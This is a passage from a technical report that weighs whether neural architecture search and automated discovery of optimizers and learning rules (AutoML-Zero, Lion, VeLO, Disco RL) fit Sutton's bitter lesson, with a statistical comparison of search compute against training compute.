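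The features that did matter resembled patterns from hand-designed networks. When Wan and colleagues required random cells to follow a few of these patterns, the cells matched or beat the best published searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is much better evidence than the high average alone that the searches were rediscovering human knowledge.

### Whether the fading of architecture search fits the lesson

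These results suggest a way to reconcile the three claims from the start of the report. If most of the accuracy came from human choices, the cell-based searches were closer to Sutton's knowledge-based methods than their use of computation suggests. Sutton expects such methods to do well at first and then plateau. The cell-based searches set records in 2017 and 2018, but by then their spaces contained mostly good networks, so further search could improve little. On this reading, architecture search was not the general method that the second claim describes, and the bitter lesson would lead us to expect its decline.

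One objection is that people define every search space, just as they choose a language model's architecture, training procedure and data. The question, as with Deep Blue, is therefore how much the human choices determined and how much they left to computation.

One way to estimate how much human knowledge a search space contains is to measure how well randomly chosen architectures from it perform. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new space train a number of these and report the mean and standard deviation of their performance. A high mean with a small spread indicates that good results come mostly from how people designed the space. If the mean is low and the spread is large, the search has more room to improve on random choice, and we can test whether it does.

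The same test helps with language models if we apply it to the weights instead of the architecture. A network with random weights would classify about 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, since there are ten classes, and training the weights (the inner loop) raises this to about 97 percent. That is a gain of about 87 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 from architecture search (the outer loop) in DARTS. A transformer with random weights is also useless at predicting text. People make many choices in designing a language model, but the model can do almost nothing until it is trained. The test does not count the knowledge in the training data, so it does not answer Rogers's objection to language models.

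*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides a good test of the measure for architectures. It compares three increasingly large spaces of networks for ImageNet. Every network had to run within a fixed time on a mobile device. In the smallest space, people had fixed the number of filters in each layer. In the two larger spaces, the search chose this number, and the largest also allowed more variation within each layer. The table gives the percentage of validation images classified correctly.

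| Search space | Possible architectures | Random networks, mean and spread | Best of 20 random networks | Searched network | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10^21 | 74.1 ± 0.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10^28 | 72.1 ± 1.5 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| MobileNetV3-like | 10^43 | 71.7 ± 1.7 | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

Testing 20 random networks takes about as much computation as one run of the search, and the search beat this random testing by 0.9 points in the smallest space, 2.0 in the second and 2.5 in the largest. Removing the fixed filter counts made the average random network two points worse, but the network found by the search was as good as before. So the filter counts contained useful knowledge, but computation could replace it.

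This result is evidence against treating all architecture search as built-in knowledge. The knowledge in a space may not always be human either, because the people who fixed those filter counts had modeled them on the results of an earlier search that used more compute. But even in the largest space, the search only matched a reference model from previous work, and Bender and colleagues had built each space around a family of networks they already knew to be good.

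By this measure, the argument that people had already done most of the design is strong for the DARTS space and weaker for the larger mobile spaces. The original NASNet space is harder to classify, but evolution and reinforcement learning outperformed 20,000 random draws from it. AutoML-Zero, a later search that assembled learning programs from basic mathematical operations, left far more to computation than any of these.

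The spread is an imperfect measure because it depends on which architectures are sampled. The collection that Wan and colleagues analyzed has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, more than three times the figure from Yang and colleagues for the same space, partly because it mixes random architectures with the results of more than ten search methods. The spread also misses knowledge that enters through the starting point. The search by So and colleagues began from the transformer, and Woehrle and colleagues describe a very broad space in which evolution can also start from a network that people already know works. Random architectures from such a space may perform poorly even though the search begins with a very good design.

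A more serious problem for the argument is that the rival transformer contained even more human design. People made all of its architectural choices, whereas the NASNet controller made 50 of the choices in its network. Knowledge in the search space can explain why search gained so little over random sampling, but it can't by itself explain why a network designed entirely by people did better.

To explain the decline of cell-based search, a defender of the lesson has to compare the finished networks. Every operation in the NASNet search space that combined information from different places in an image did so within a small window. The transformer's self-attention lets any part of the input draw on any other. In this respect the transformer assumes less about its data, although people made more of the decisions about its design. The decline of cell-based search then fits the historical reading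 of the lesson, in which systems with fewer assumptions win. It doesn't support the forecast that automated search will take over design, because people found the less restrictive operation.

### What later benchmarks found

The 2019 baselines tested methods from 2018 and 2019, mostly on small image datasets. Later evaluations of the methods that needed less compute had similar results. *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites a comparison in which leading search algorithms did about as well on average as a random policy. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reported that weight sharing could improve on random search, but not consistently. In one case, a search with shared weights had only a 61 percent chance of beating random search in the same time.

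Researchers also built benchmarks by training every network in a small search space in advance, so that a search could look up each result instead of training the network. This let them compare strategies within one space using little compute, but Geada and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* that these benchmarks depend heavily on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) brought together 25 combinations of search space and dataset. Methods that did well on the two most popular benchmarks did not necessarily do well in other spaces, so a result from the DARTS space alone is weak evidence about architecture search in general.

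Search looks better on tasks for which people have less design experience. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, collected published results for seven unusual classification tasks, such as predicting the outcome of a chess game from the position. ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed image network, had an average error of 26.2 percent. The best of six conventional search methods, chosen separately for each task, averaged 15.0 percent, though choosing the best method this way favors search. Three of the six methods were forms of random search or evolution, and all six worked in spaces that people had designed. On other tasks the results were mixed. A descendant of DARTS had an error of 48 percent on spherical images, compared with 67 percent for an expert design, but on muscle signals it had twice the error of the expert design.

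Jeong and colleagues write that search spaces are still designed by hand, and they try to give this job to a language model. The model first proposes complete architectures, and the system trains them and returns the results to the model. The model then divides the best architecture into replaceable parts and writes alternatives for each, and an ordinary evolutionary search looks for the best combination. The model's own design beat the best published baseline on 10 of 17 tasks before the evolutionary search began, and the full system did so on 11. The search improved most of the designs, in one case reducing the error from 45.1 to 38.7 percent. Still, most of the advantage over earlier methods came from the designer, as it had in the cell-based spaces, though the designer was now a model that had learned about architectures from the research literature.

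## Searches with fewer human choices built in

The cell-based spaces were a weak test of Sutton's forecast because people had made so many of the design choices before the search began. A better test would leave more of those choices to computation. In May 2019, two months after Sutton's essay, the AI researcher Jeff Clune argued that methods that do this could eventually produce general AI. Several groups have since tried parts of his proposal.

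### Clune's argument for AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two ways of building general AI. In the manual approach, researchers invent building blocks such as convolution and attention, and someone eventually has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn the blocks and how to combine them. It would have to design architectures, design learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune's case for it has four premises:

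1. Hand-designed parts of AI systems have repeatedly given way to learned ones, which work better and apply to more tasks.
2. The same will happen to architectures and learning algorithms.
3. Enough computation will become available to search for them.
4. An algorithm can generate environments that lead agents to general intelligence.

Clune's clearest example for the first premise is the replacement of hand-designed features by learned ones in computer vision, which Sutton also used. He also points to biological evolution as proof that a simple process can produce intelligence. But he concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", so it doesn't show that anyone could get enough computing power to build an artificial version.

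Clune considers generating environments the hardest part and the one researchers understand least. An agent can become very good at Go by playing against itself, but no amount of Go will teach it to drive or write poetry. An algorithm would therefore have to keep inventing new kinds of challenges, and Clune admits he doesn't know what to reward it for.

For architectures and learning algorithms, the second premise is the weakest. In vision, the inner loop learned the new features using gradients, which the outer loop often lacks. Clune's direct evidence was that searched architectures held the records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. He concluded from this that search would replace hand design "in the years and decades to come". Those records came from cell-based search spaces, so they are poor evidence that search can manage without human design. He responds to the objection about cost by saying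 that training deep networks was also expensive in 2010.

Clune expected the manual approach to produce better systems in the near to middle term, and said he would be much more confident in his own approach if vastly more computation became available immediately. Like Sutton, he gave no date, so the success of the hand-designed transformer doesn't refute him. We can still look at how well searches work with fewer built-in choices, and whether more computation helps them.

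### Learning programs built from basic mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) went furthest in removing human choices. They used evolution to write complete learning programs, including the model and the rule that trains it. Each program has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, for instance by choosing initial weights. Predict receives an example and computes an answer. Learn also receives the correct answer and can change the memory. To score a program, the system runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on validation examples.

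Every line of a program applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The programs do not have to be neural networks. Evolution worked much as it had in the earlier search for image networks by Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, but it started with empty programs. A random change could insert or delete a line, rewrite a whole function, or alter one of the inputs to an operation.

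Good programs are extremely rare in this space. The researchers generated data in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of eight inputs, and counted how many random programs did better than a standard linear model. Only about one in 10 million did, even though the researchers had limited the programs' operations and length to those of known solutions. For other trivial tasks, good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the weighted sums, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. In the DARTS space, by contrast, a random architecture was almost as good as a searched one.

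When good candidates are this rare, each test has to take very little compute. The main tasks were to distinguish two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The researchers used a random matrix to compress each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The system also detected programs that behaved like earlier ones and reused their scores. It could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, whereas Zoph and Le's search had used many GPU-hours on each network.

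In one experiment, evolved programs had to match the answers of small neural networks with random weights. When there was only one such network to match, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. This no longer worked with many networks, such as 100, and evolution instead produced a two-layer network along with backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight should change. But for this experiment the researchers had allowed only the operations that two-layer networks need.

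They allowed the full set of operations for the CIFAR-10 tasks. On pairs of classes the search had not used, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 runs. The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length, and made predictions with the sum of its weights from all of training. People had already developed techniques like all of these. The researchers then tested the program on full-size images and on other datasets, always with two classes at a time. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

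| Source of the tasks | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the researchers spent as much computation tuning the two hand-designed models as they had spent finding and tuning the evolved program. But a two-layer network was a very weak baseline by 2020. The evolved program distinguished two classes with 84 percent accuracy, while random architectures from the DARTS space distinguished all ten with about 97 percent. The programs could not express convolution, and they handled one example at a time, so they could not use methods that depend on a whole batch. Evolution also had to discover each additional layer separately.

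After the search, Real and colleagues still had to edit the evolved programs by hand. A program might use an unrelated calculation as its learning rate (the size of its steps) because the result happened to suit the small tasks. The researchers had to find such lines and replace them with constants they could tune. AutoML-Zero is good evidence that search can recover important ideas from very little built-in knowledge, but it did not come close to the hand-designed methods in use at the time.

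### The Lion optimizer

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) later used the same approach to search only for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and kept the rest of the training process fixed. Its programs could combine 45 mathematical functions in any number of lines. The search started from AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimizer for large networks. Without this starting point it would have had little chance of succeeding, because the best of more than two million random programs was significantly worse than AdamW.

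The system tested a program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. The training tasks the programs were intended for could be more than 10,000 times as large and take days on 512 newer chips. One search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so the system had to test only 20,000 to 30,000. With repeated searches, the project took about 3,000 TPU-days.

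Programs sometimes kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. This happened early in half of the 50 searches examined. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks about 10 times as large, and only those that beat the baseline went on to tasks 100 times as large as the originals.

Software then removed the lines that had no effect on the result. The researchers removed others that made no noticeable difference, and rewrote what was left in a simpler form. One part of the evolved program, for example, divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the number's sign. The final optimizer, Lion, fits in three lines:

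$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\left(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\right)$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_{t-1})$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $m_t$ is a running average of gradients, $w_t$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rule pulls weights toward zero. By default, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. AdamW keeps a second running average, of squared gradients, and uses it to scale the step for each weight. Lion uses only the sign, so $u_t$ has the same size for every weight, and it needs less memory because it doesn't store the second average.

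Hand-designed optimizers had already used the sign operation. Lion's new element was its pair of averaging rates, which keeps a longer history of gradients while still giving the latest one more weight. When Chen and colleagues used one rate for both purposes, ImageNet accuracy fell below AdamW's.

Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer, an image network based on self-attention, from 75.5 to 77.4 percent. On a much larger collection of photographs, it cut the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of five. It also trained language models up to twice as fast on small datasets. But its advantage over hand design largely disappeared in the experiment most similar to the training of a large language model, which trained models of up to 7.5 billion weights on a large, high-quality text collection. There, Lion reached the same perplexity as the hand-designed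 optimizer Adafactor. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on language benchmarks, though the researchers considered perplexity more reliable.

Google has used Lion in production to predict clicks on search advertisements. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) reports that Lion matches or outperforms the Adam family on several large tasks and saves memory. According to another survey, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump in Lion's sign function can keep some models from converging, and a refined version uses a smooth function instead. The evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also produced sign-based updates but kept parts of Adam. That search tested its candidates on runs of only 500 steps, so the result may not hold for longer training.

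### VeLO, a learned optimizer

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network as the optimizer instead of a short, readable formula like Lion. At each step the network receives information such as the gradients, their running averages, the current error and the fraction of training completed, and outputs a change for every weight. The researchers designed the network and took some of its inputs from Adam, but training in the outer loop determined how it turns those inputs into updates.

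In the outer loop, software generated a large variety of training tasks by sampling the type of model, its size and its dataset. The system made small random changes to the optimizer, used the altered versions to train models from start to finish, and moved the optimizer toward the changes that reduced the final training error. The researchers spent about 4,000 TPU-months on this. That was a hundred times the computation of their previous attempt and about 40 times the chip time of the Lion project, though the two projects' chips may not have been equally fast.

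On 83 small test tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, although nobody tuned VeLO for the individual tasks. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than 40,000 steps to match what VeLO achieved in 10,000. VeLO also beat a close relative of Adam on more than 85 percent of the tasks, even after 1,000 attempts to tune that optimizer for each task. It outperformed two earlier learned optimizers as well, which is some evidence that the additional computation helped, although the researchers had also improved the design.

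Metz and colleagues found that VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor. It also deteriorated as training approached and passed 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs used to train it. In one task, predicting the properties of materials, VeLO did far better than a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps or more, longer training produced a worse model.

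The outer loop had always started with randomly initialized models, and VeLO had trouble continuing to train partly trained ones. Its training tasks also did not include reinforcement learning. When VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot with one reinforcement learning method, the robot walked but earned considerably less reward than with Adam. With another method, the robot learned only to stand still.

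A later evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), found problems closer to VeLO's intended use. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on four tasks from a public benchmark. VeLO had no consistent advantage, even though the hand-designed optimizers were untuned. It had the lowest training error on a task involving molecules. On ImageNet, it had the lowest validation error, but its training error was more than twice that of the best competitor. It did not reach fixed targets faster than the hand-designed optimizers.

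Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because users have to specify the number of training steps in advance. On a task about advertisement clicks, VeLO reached the training target in time only when they set this number to 75 percent of the available budget. On the molecule task, it did so only when they specified the full budget.

These results matter because training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, which is worthwhile only if VeLO speeds up a lot of later training. A fourfold speedup would save three-quarters of the computation, so VeLO would make up for its own training once it had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of training with Adam. Without a speedup, it would never do so. Learned optimizers might still work for large models, since VeLO's training included hardly any, but adding them to the outer loop would make every evaluation take more computation.

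### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The strongest case for automated discovery comes from reinforcement learning. Many hand-designed learning rules have the agent predict its future reward and use the prediction to improve its choices. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presented a method that discovers both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. A later method from Google DeepMind (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, was much more successful.

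The abstract, quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, describes a search with two loops. In the inner loop, a population of agents learned in many complex environments. The outer loop used all their experience to improve the rule that updates each agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) and its predictions. On their project page, *disco rl*, the researchers report that the predictions identified what they call novel features of upcoming events, including large rewards and how random the agent's own choices would soon be.

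The first version, Disco57, is named after the 57 Atari video games in which the agents learned. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it averaged 13.86 across the middle half of its Atari results, on a scale where a human player scores 1, and outperformed the earlier hand-designed rules. The search had used the same games, so this result alone doesn't show that the rule is general, although researchers have also developed hand-designed rules on Atari for years.

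The rule also worked on benchmarks that played no part in its discovery, which is better evidence. These benchmarks included ProcGen (a set of games with automatically generated levels), the survival game Crafter, and NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and performed even better. This result best fits Sutton's forecast, because the outer loop found a better rule when it had more experience to learn from. But the comparison covers only two discovery runs, and the second had both more environments and more variety, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

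Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods that scale with data and computation may lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms in future. It is less clear how much of their success depended on this particular method. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared different ways of discovering such algorithms. The experiment supports Clune's premise about learning algorithms but not the one about generating environments, because people made the games.

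### Where the search tests resembled the final use

The discovered rule did best of the four, and its tests were the most realistic. Its agents had to earn rewards in complete video games, and the rule later had to train new agents to do the same. VeLO allows a more direct comparison because the optimizer stayed the same. It excelled on small tasks that resembled its training tasks but fell behind on models with more than 500 million weights. Few of its training tasks had involved models with even 25 million.

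Chen and colleagues narrowed the gap for Lion by adding tests of intermediate size. Lion kept its advantage on large vision transformers, but not in perplexity on the largest text collection. AutoML-Zero's short tests were smaller than ordinary image classification and also a different kind of task. Multiplying each picture by a random matrix mixed all its pixels together, so programs could not benefit from treating neighboring pixels as related. Even if the search space had contained convolution, these tests would not have favored programs that used it.

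The tests did not always have to match the final use closely. The discovered rule transferred to NetHack, and VeLO beat the usual optimizer at training an object detector, a kind of model it had not been trained on. But when the results of these searches failed to transfer, the final use was usually much larger or longer than the tests. With more realistic tests, the outer loop could have tried fewer candidates for the same amount of computation.

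## Whether computation spent on search pays like computation spent on training

With a fixed amount of computation, a search that tests candidates more realistically can test fewer of them. Whether this improves the search depends on how much one more candidate would improve the result. That also determines whether architecture search exploits computation in the way Sutton had in mind. He favors methods that keep improving as computation grows, so we need to compare the gain from ten times as much searching with the gain from ten times as much training. Random sampling is the easiest kind of search to analyze because earlier results don't affect later candidates.

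### The best of N random candidates

Suppose a search draws $N$ architectures at random, trains them in the same way and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The loss is the error that training reduces, and for a language model it is the logarithm of perplexity. Suppose too that the losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation $s$. Let $x$ be the number of standard deviations by which a candidate's loss falls below the average, and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a random candidate does no better than $x$.

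The best of $N$ candidates usually lies near the level that only one candidate in $N$ beats, where $N(1-\Phi(x)) = 1$. Far from the average, $1-\Phi(x)$ shrinks roughly as fast as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Solving $N e^{-x^2/2} = 1$ gives

$$x \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

so the best candidate beats the average by about $s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

This formula overestimates the gain, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend dropping it unless $N$ is enormous. The exact average is

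$$m(N) = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$. For 10,000 candidates the exact gain is $3.85s$, and the short formula gives $4.29s$. For 1,000 candidates the two figures are $3.24s$ and $3.72s$. There is also a more accurate shortcut, $m(N) \approx (0.2069 \ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$, from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

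### The return to more training

Scaling laws describe the return to training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss of transformer language models falls as a power of the training computation $C$:

$$L = A\,C^{-a}$$

Here $A$ is a constant and $a$ is the exponent. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-a}$, however much the developer has already used. The exponent is small in many language-model experiments, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so even large increases in computation reduce the loss only modestly.

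As an example, let $a$ be 0.05 and $s$ be 0.5 percent of the average loss. Training $N$ candidates takes as much computation as training one network with $N$ times the original budget, so each row of the table compares two ways of using the same amount of computation.

| N | Best candidate, in units of s | Loss reduction from testing N candidates (%) | Loss reduction from N times the training (%) |
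|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 | 29.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.9 | 36.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.4 | 49.9 |

Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 reduces the loss by about 0.3 percent, while ten times as much training reduces it by about 11 percent. A developer could match the gain from those 9,000 extra candidates by training a single network about 6 percent longer. The gap widens as computation increases, because each tenfold increase in training reduces the loss by the same proportion, while each tenfold increase in search reduces it by a smaller proportion than the last.

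### How realistic the assumptions are

The power law can't hold forever. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a version with a floor, $L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-a}$, in which the loss never falls below $L_\infty$, and treats the law as a local description with different slopes in different regimes. A floor reduces the gain from more training, but not by enough to matter here. If half the loss were floor, ten times the training would still reduce the total by more than 5 percent. The floor would have to make up about 97 percent of the loss before the gain fell to 0.3 percent. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits ordinary language models with a power law that has no floor, though only over the compute budgets it explored.

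The value of $s$ matters more. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 would help as much as ten times the training only if $s$ were about 11 percent of the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) provides a rough check. It reports results for four kinds of language model with 8 billion weights, each trained with and without an additional component. Their losses on Wikipedia text, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percent of their average. These were competent designs by people, so a random sample would vary more, but probably because it would contain more bad networks.

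Search looks more worthwhile on images. The 214 random networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 2.97 percent and a standard deviation of 0.23 points, or about 8 percent of the average error. With that spread, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates would cut the best candidate's error by about 6 percent, though some of the spread came from random seeds rather than the architectures.

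Real results also depart from a normal distribution, because it is easier to build an unusually bad network than an unusually good one. The best of 214 draws from a normal distribution should be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, but the best of Yang and colleagues' networks was only 2.3 above, and the worst was 3.7 below.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, studied the shape of this upper end directly. They ran random search 1,024 times in each of three settings: training a small language model, adapting an existing one to a new task, and training an image classifier. They varied mostly training settings such as the learning rate, so the results apply to architectures only by analogy. Near the best settings, the loss behaved like a bowl with random noise added. If $\alpha$ is the loss at the bottom of the bowl and $\gamma$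 is the number of settings that really matter, the probability that a random candidate has a loss below $y$ is proportional to $(y-\alpha)^{\gamma/2}$. Setting this probability to one in $N$ shows how the remaining gap shrinks:

$$y_N - \alpha \;\propto\; N^{-2/\gamma}$$

If four settings matter, trying ten times as many candidates would close about two-thirds of the remaining gap to $\alpha$. This is much faster than the normal distribution implies, but the search cannot go past $\alpha$. Once it is close, further improvement requires a larger search space or longer training.

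After that point the best score may keep improving through luck. Lourie and colleagues retrained the image classifier 128 times at each of several fixed settings, and for all but the worst settings the results followed a bell curve. A search that keeps the best of many noisy scores is therefore partly selecting for a lucky random seed, and that advantage doesn't carry over to a larger model.

The comparison favors training most when search is assumed to draw its candidates independently. According to *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015), the best of 59 independent random draws has at least a 95 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent, whatever the distribution. Random search has this general guarantee but can't take advantage of any regularity in the problem. Evolution can, because it draws new candidates from near earlier successful ones.

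A search could divide 10,000 tests into 100 rounds of 100, with each round testing variations of the previous winner. If the candidates' scores in each round are centered on that winner's score with a spread of only $s/10$, each round gains about $0.25s$. The whole search then gains about $25s$, more than six times as much as 10,000 independent draws. This estimate is optimistic because most random changes make a good network worse and improvements run out as the search approaches the best design in its space.

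Whether gains accumulate like this depends on the search space. In AutoML-Zero, evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks became harder, whereas in the DARTS space the average random network was already almost as good as a searched one. The slow growth of $m(N)$ therefore describes search well in narrow spaces full of good networks, but poorly in broad spaces where good candidates are rare and small improvements lead to larger ones.

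### When a search repays its computation

Comparing equal amounts of search and training also leaves out reuse. A developer who trains a network for longer gets one better network, whereas anyone can use a better architecture in every later training run. Suppose that later training with the old design would take computation $T$, and that the new design reaches the same loss with a fraction $g$ less. If the search takes computation $S$, the total with search is $S + (1-g)T$. This is less than $T$ when

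$$S < gT$$

A speedup by a factor of $k$ saves a fraction $g = 1 - 1/k$ of the training computation. The estimate that VeLO had to replace about 5,300 TPU-months of training uses this formula.

A small exponent makes search look much better by this standard. When loss falls slowly with computation, even a slight reduction in loss is worth a lot of training. In the worked example, the best of 1,000 candidates has a loss 1.6 percent below average, and an average network would need about 39 percent more training to match it. That corresponds to a $g$ of 28 percent. The general formula is

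$$g = 1 - \left(1 - s\,m(N)\right)^{1/a}$$

with $s$ expressed as a fraction of the loss.

The first 1,000 candidates are therefore worth testing as long as each test takes less than about 1/3,600 of the computation used in the later training. Another 9,000 candidates raise $g$ only from 28 to 32 percent, so they are worth testing only if each test takes less than about 1/200,000 of that computation. If each test takes a fixed amount of computation, the search with the largest net gain in this example uses roughly 2 percent as much computation as the later training. A developer with more computation for training should then search more, but should still put most of the additional computation into training.

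According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), the search for the Evolved Transformer ran on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days and used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity. The resulting design reached the accuracy of a large transformer on English-to-German translation with 25 percent less energy. At that rate, the design had to replace 30 megawatt-hours of ordinary transformer training to save as much energy as the search used. Google then used the design for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights whose training took 232 megawatt-hours. The paper estimates that this one reuse saved about 15 times the carbon emissions of the search.

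Google's later search, which found the Primer architecture, looks even better. *Primer* (2021) reports that the search took 1,146 TPU-days, and *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that Primer matched the original transformer's quality 4.2 times as fast. That is a $g$ of 76 percent, so the search would recover the computation it used after Primer replaced about 1,500 TPU-days of the original transformer's training on the same chips.

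These calculations depend on an accurate value of $g$, which is easy to overestimate. As Allen-Zhu points out, developers of new optimizers claimed savings of 29 to 50 percent over AdamW. When other researchers tuned AdamW properly, the saving fell to at most 9 percent for models with 1.2 billion weights. The value of $g$ must also hold at the size of the later training runs, but most searches measure it on much smaller networks.

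A search can therefore be worth the computation it uses, as both of Google's seem to have been, without being the kind of method that Sutton's lesson favors. Those methods keep producing better results as they are given more computation, and independent sampling does badly by that standard. A defender of architecture search has to rely on strategies that learn from earlier candidates, and how fast they learn depends on what each test reveals.

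### One score per network and a gradient for every weight

Zoph and Le's search used 800 GPUs for 28 days and gave its controller 12,800 scores, one for each trained network. Ordinary training provides far more feedback. For the largest image network in their paper, a single training step produces 37.4 million numbers, one for how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Backpropagation calculates them all together, using a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Estimating them from the loss alone would require changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, which would take 37.4 million runs for a single step.

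Specifying one architecture out of the $10^{35}$ in the NASNet space takes about 116 bits of information, equivalent to 116 yes-or-no answers. Choosing the best of 10,000 independent candidates supplies at most about 13 bits. The evolutionary search by Real and colleagues chose the best of 25 networks in each cycle, which supplies at most about 4.6 bits, but these could accumulate over thousands of cycles. Neither kind of search has to find the single best architecture to do well, because many in that space are nearly as good.

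Gradients have limits too. They are noisy because each training step uses only a few examples. They also describe only small changes, so they can improve a network's weights but can't indicate whether to add self-attention. The outer loop of architecture search learns more slowly than the inner loop of training, but it can test changes to the architecture, which training keeps fixed.

Some outer loops get more than one score per run. DARTS uses gradients, but on CIFAR-10 it was only slightly better than random search with shared weights. Better feedback could not help much in a space where most networks were already good. The reinforcement-learning rule discovered by Oh and colleagues may be a better guide to what rich feedback can do, because its outer loop learned from all of its agents' experience. VeLO's outer loop evaluated each change using only the final training error of whole runs.

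### Why small tests decide the outcome

Since each full test yields so little information, searches rely on proxy evaluation to reduce the computation each test needs. An earlier outside estimate of the emissions from the Evolved Transformer search was 88 times too high because it assumed that the search had tested candidates at full size. The search had used networks of about 64 million weights and enlarged only the best designs.

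Let $r$ be the correlation between a candidate's score in the small test and its performance at full size. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gain from choosing the best small-scale score is

$$\text{gain at full size} = r\,s\,m(N)$$

Suppose one small test takes 1/10,000 of the computation of a full training run and $r$ is only 0.5. The search can then test 10,000 candidates with the computation of one full run, and the winner will beat the average at full size by about $1.9s$. Without the proxy, the search would have to train about 23 networks in full to do as well, so even a mediocre proxy can save a lot of computation.

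The formula also shows when a search should use fewer, more realistic tests. The gain is proportional to the correlation $r$ but grows very slowly with the number of candidates $N$. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 10,000 loses about 16 percent of the gain, which a search can recover by raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6. If a test that takes ten times as much computation raises $r$ by more than that, the search should use it.

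However, the winner of a large search is unlikely to be the best design at full size. Unless the two measures are perfectly correlated, the chance that the same candidate comes first both in the search and at full size falls toward $1/N$ as the number of candidates $N$ grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes this effect and notes that the top scorers on one measure will still be well above average on the other. A larger search therefore still finds a decent design but is more likely to miss the best one.

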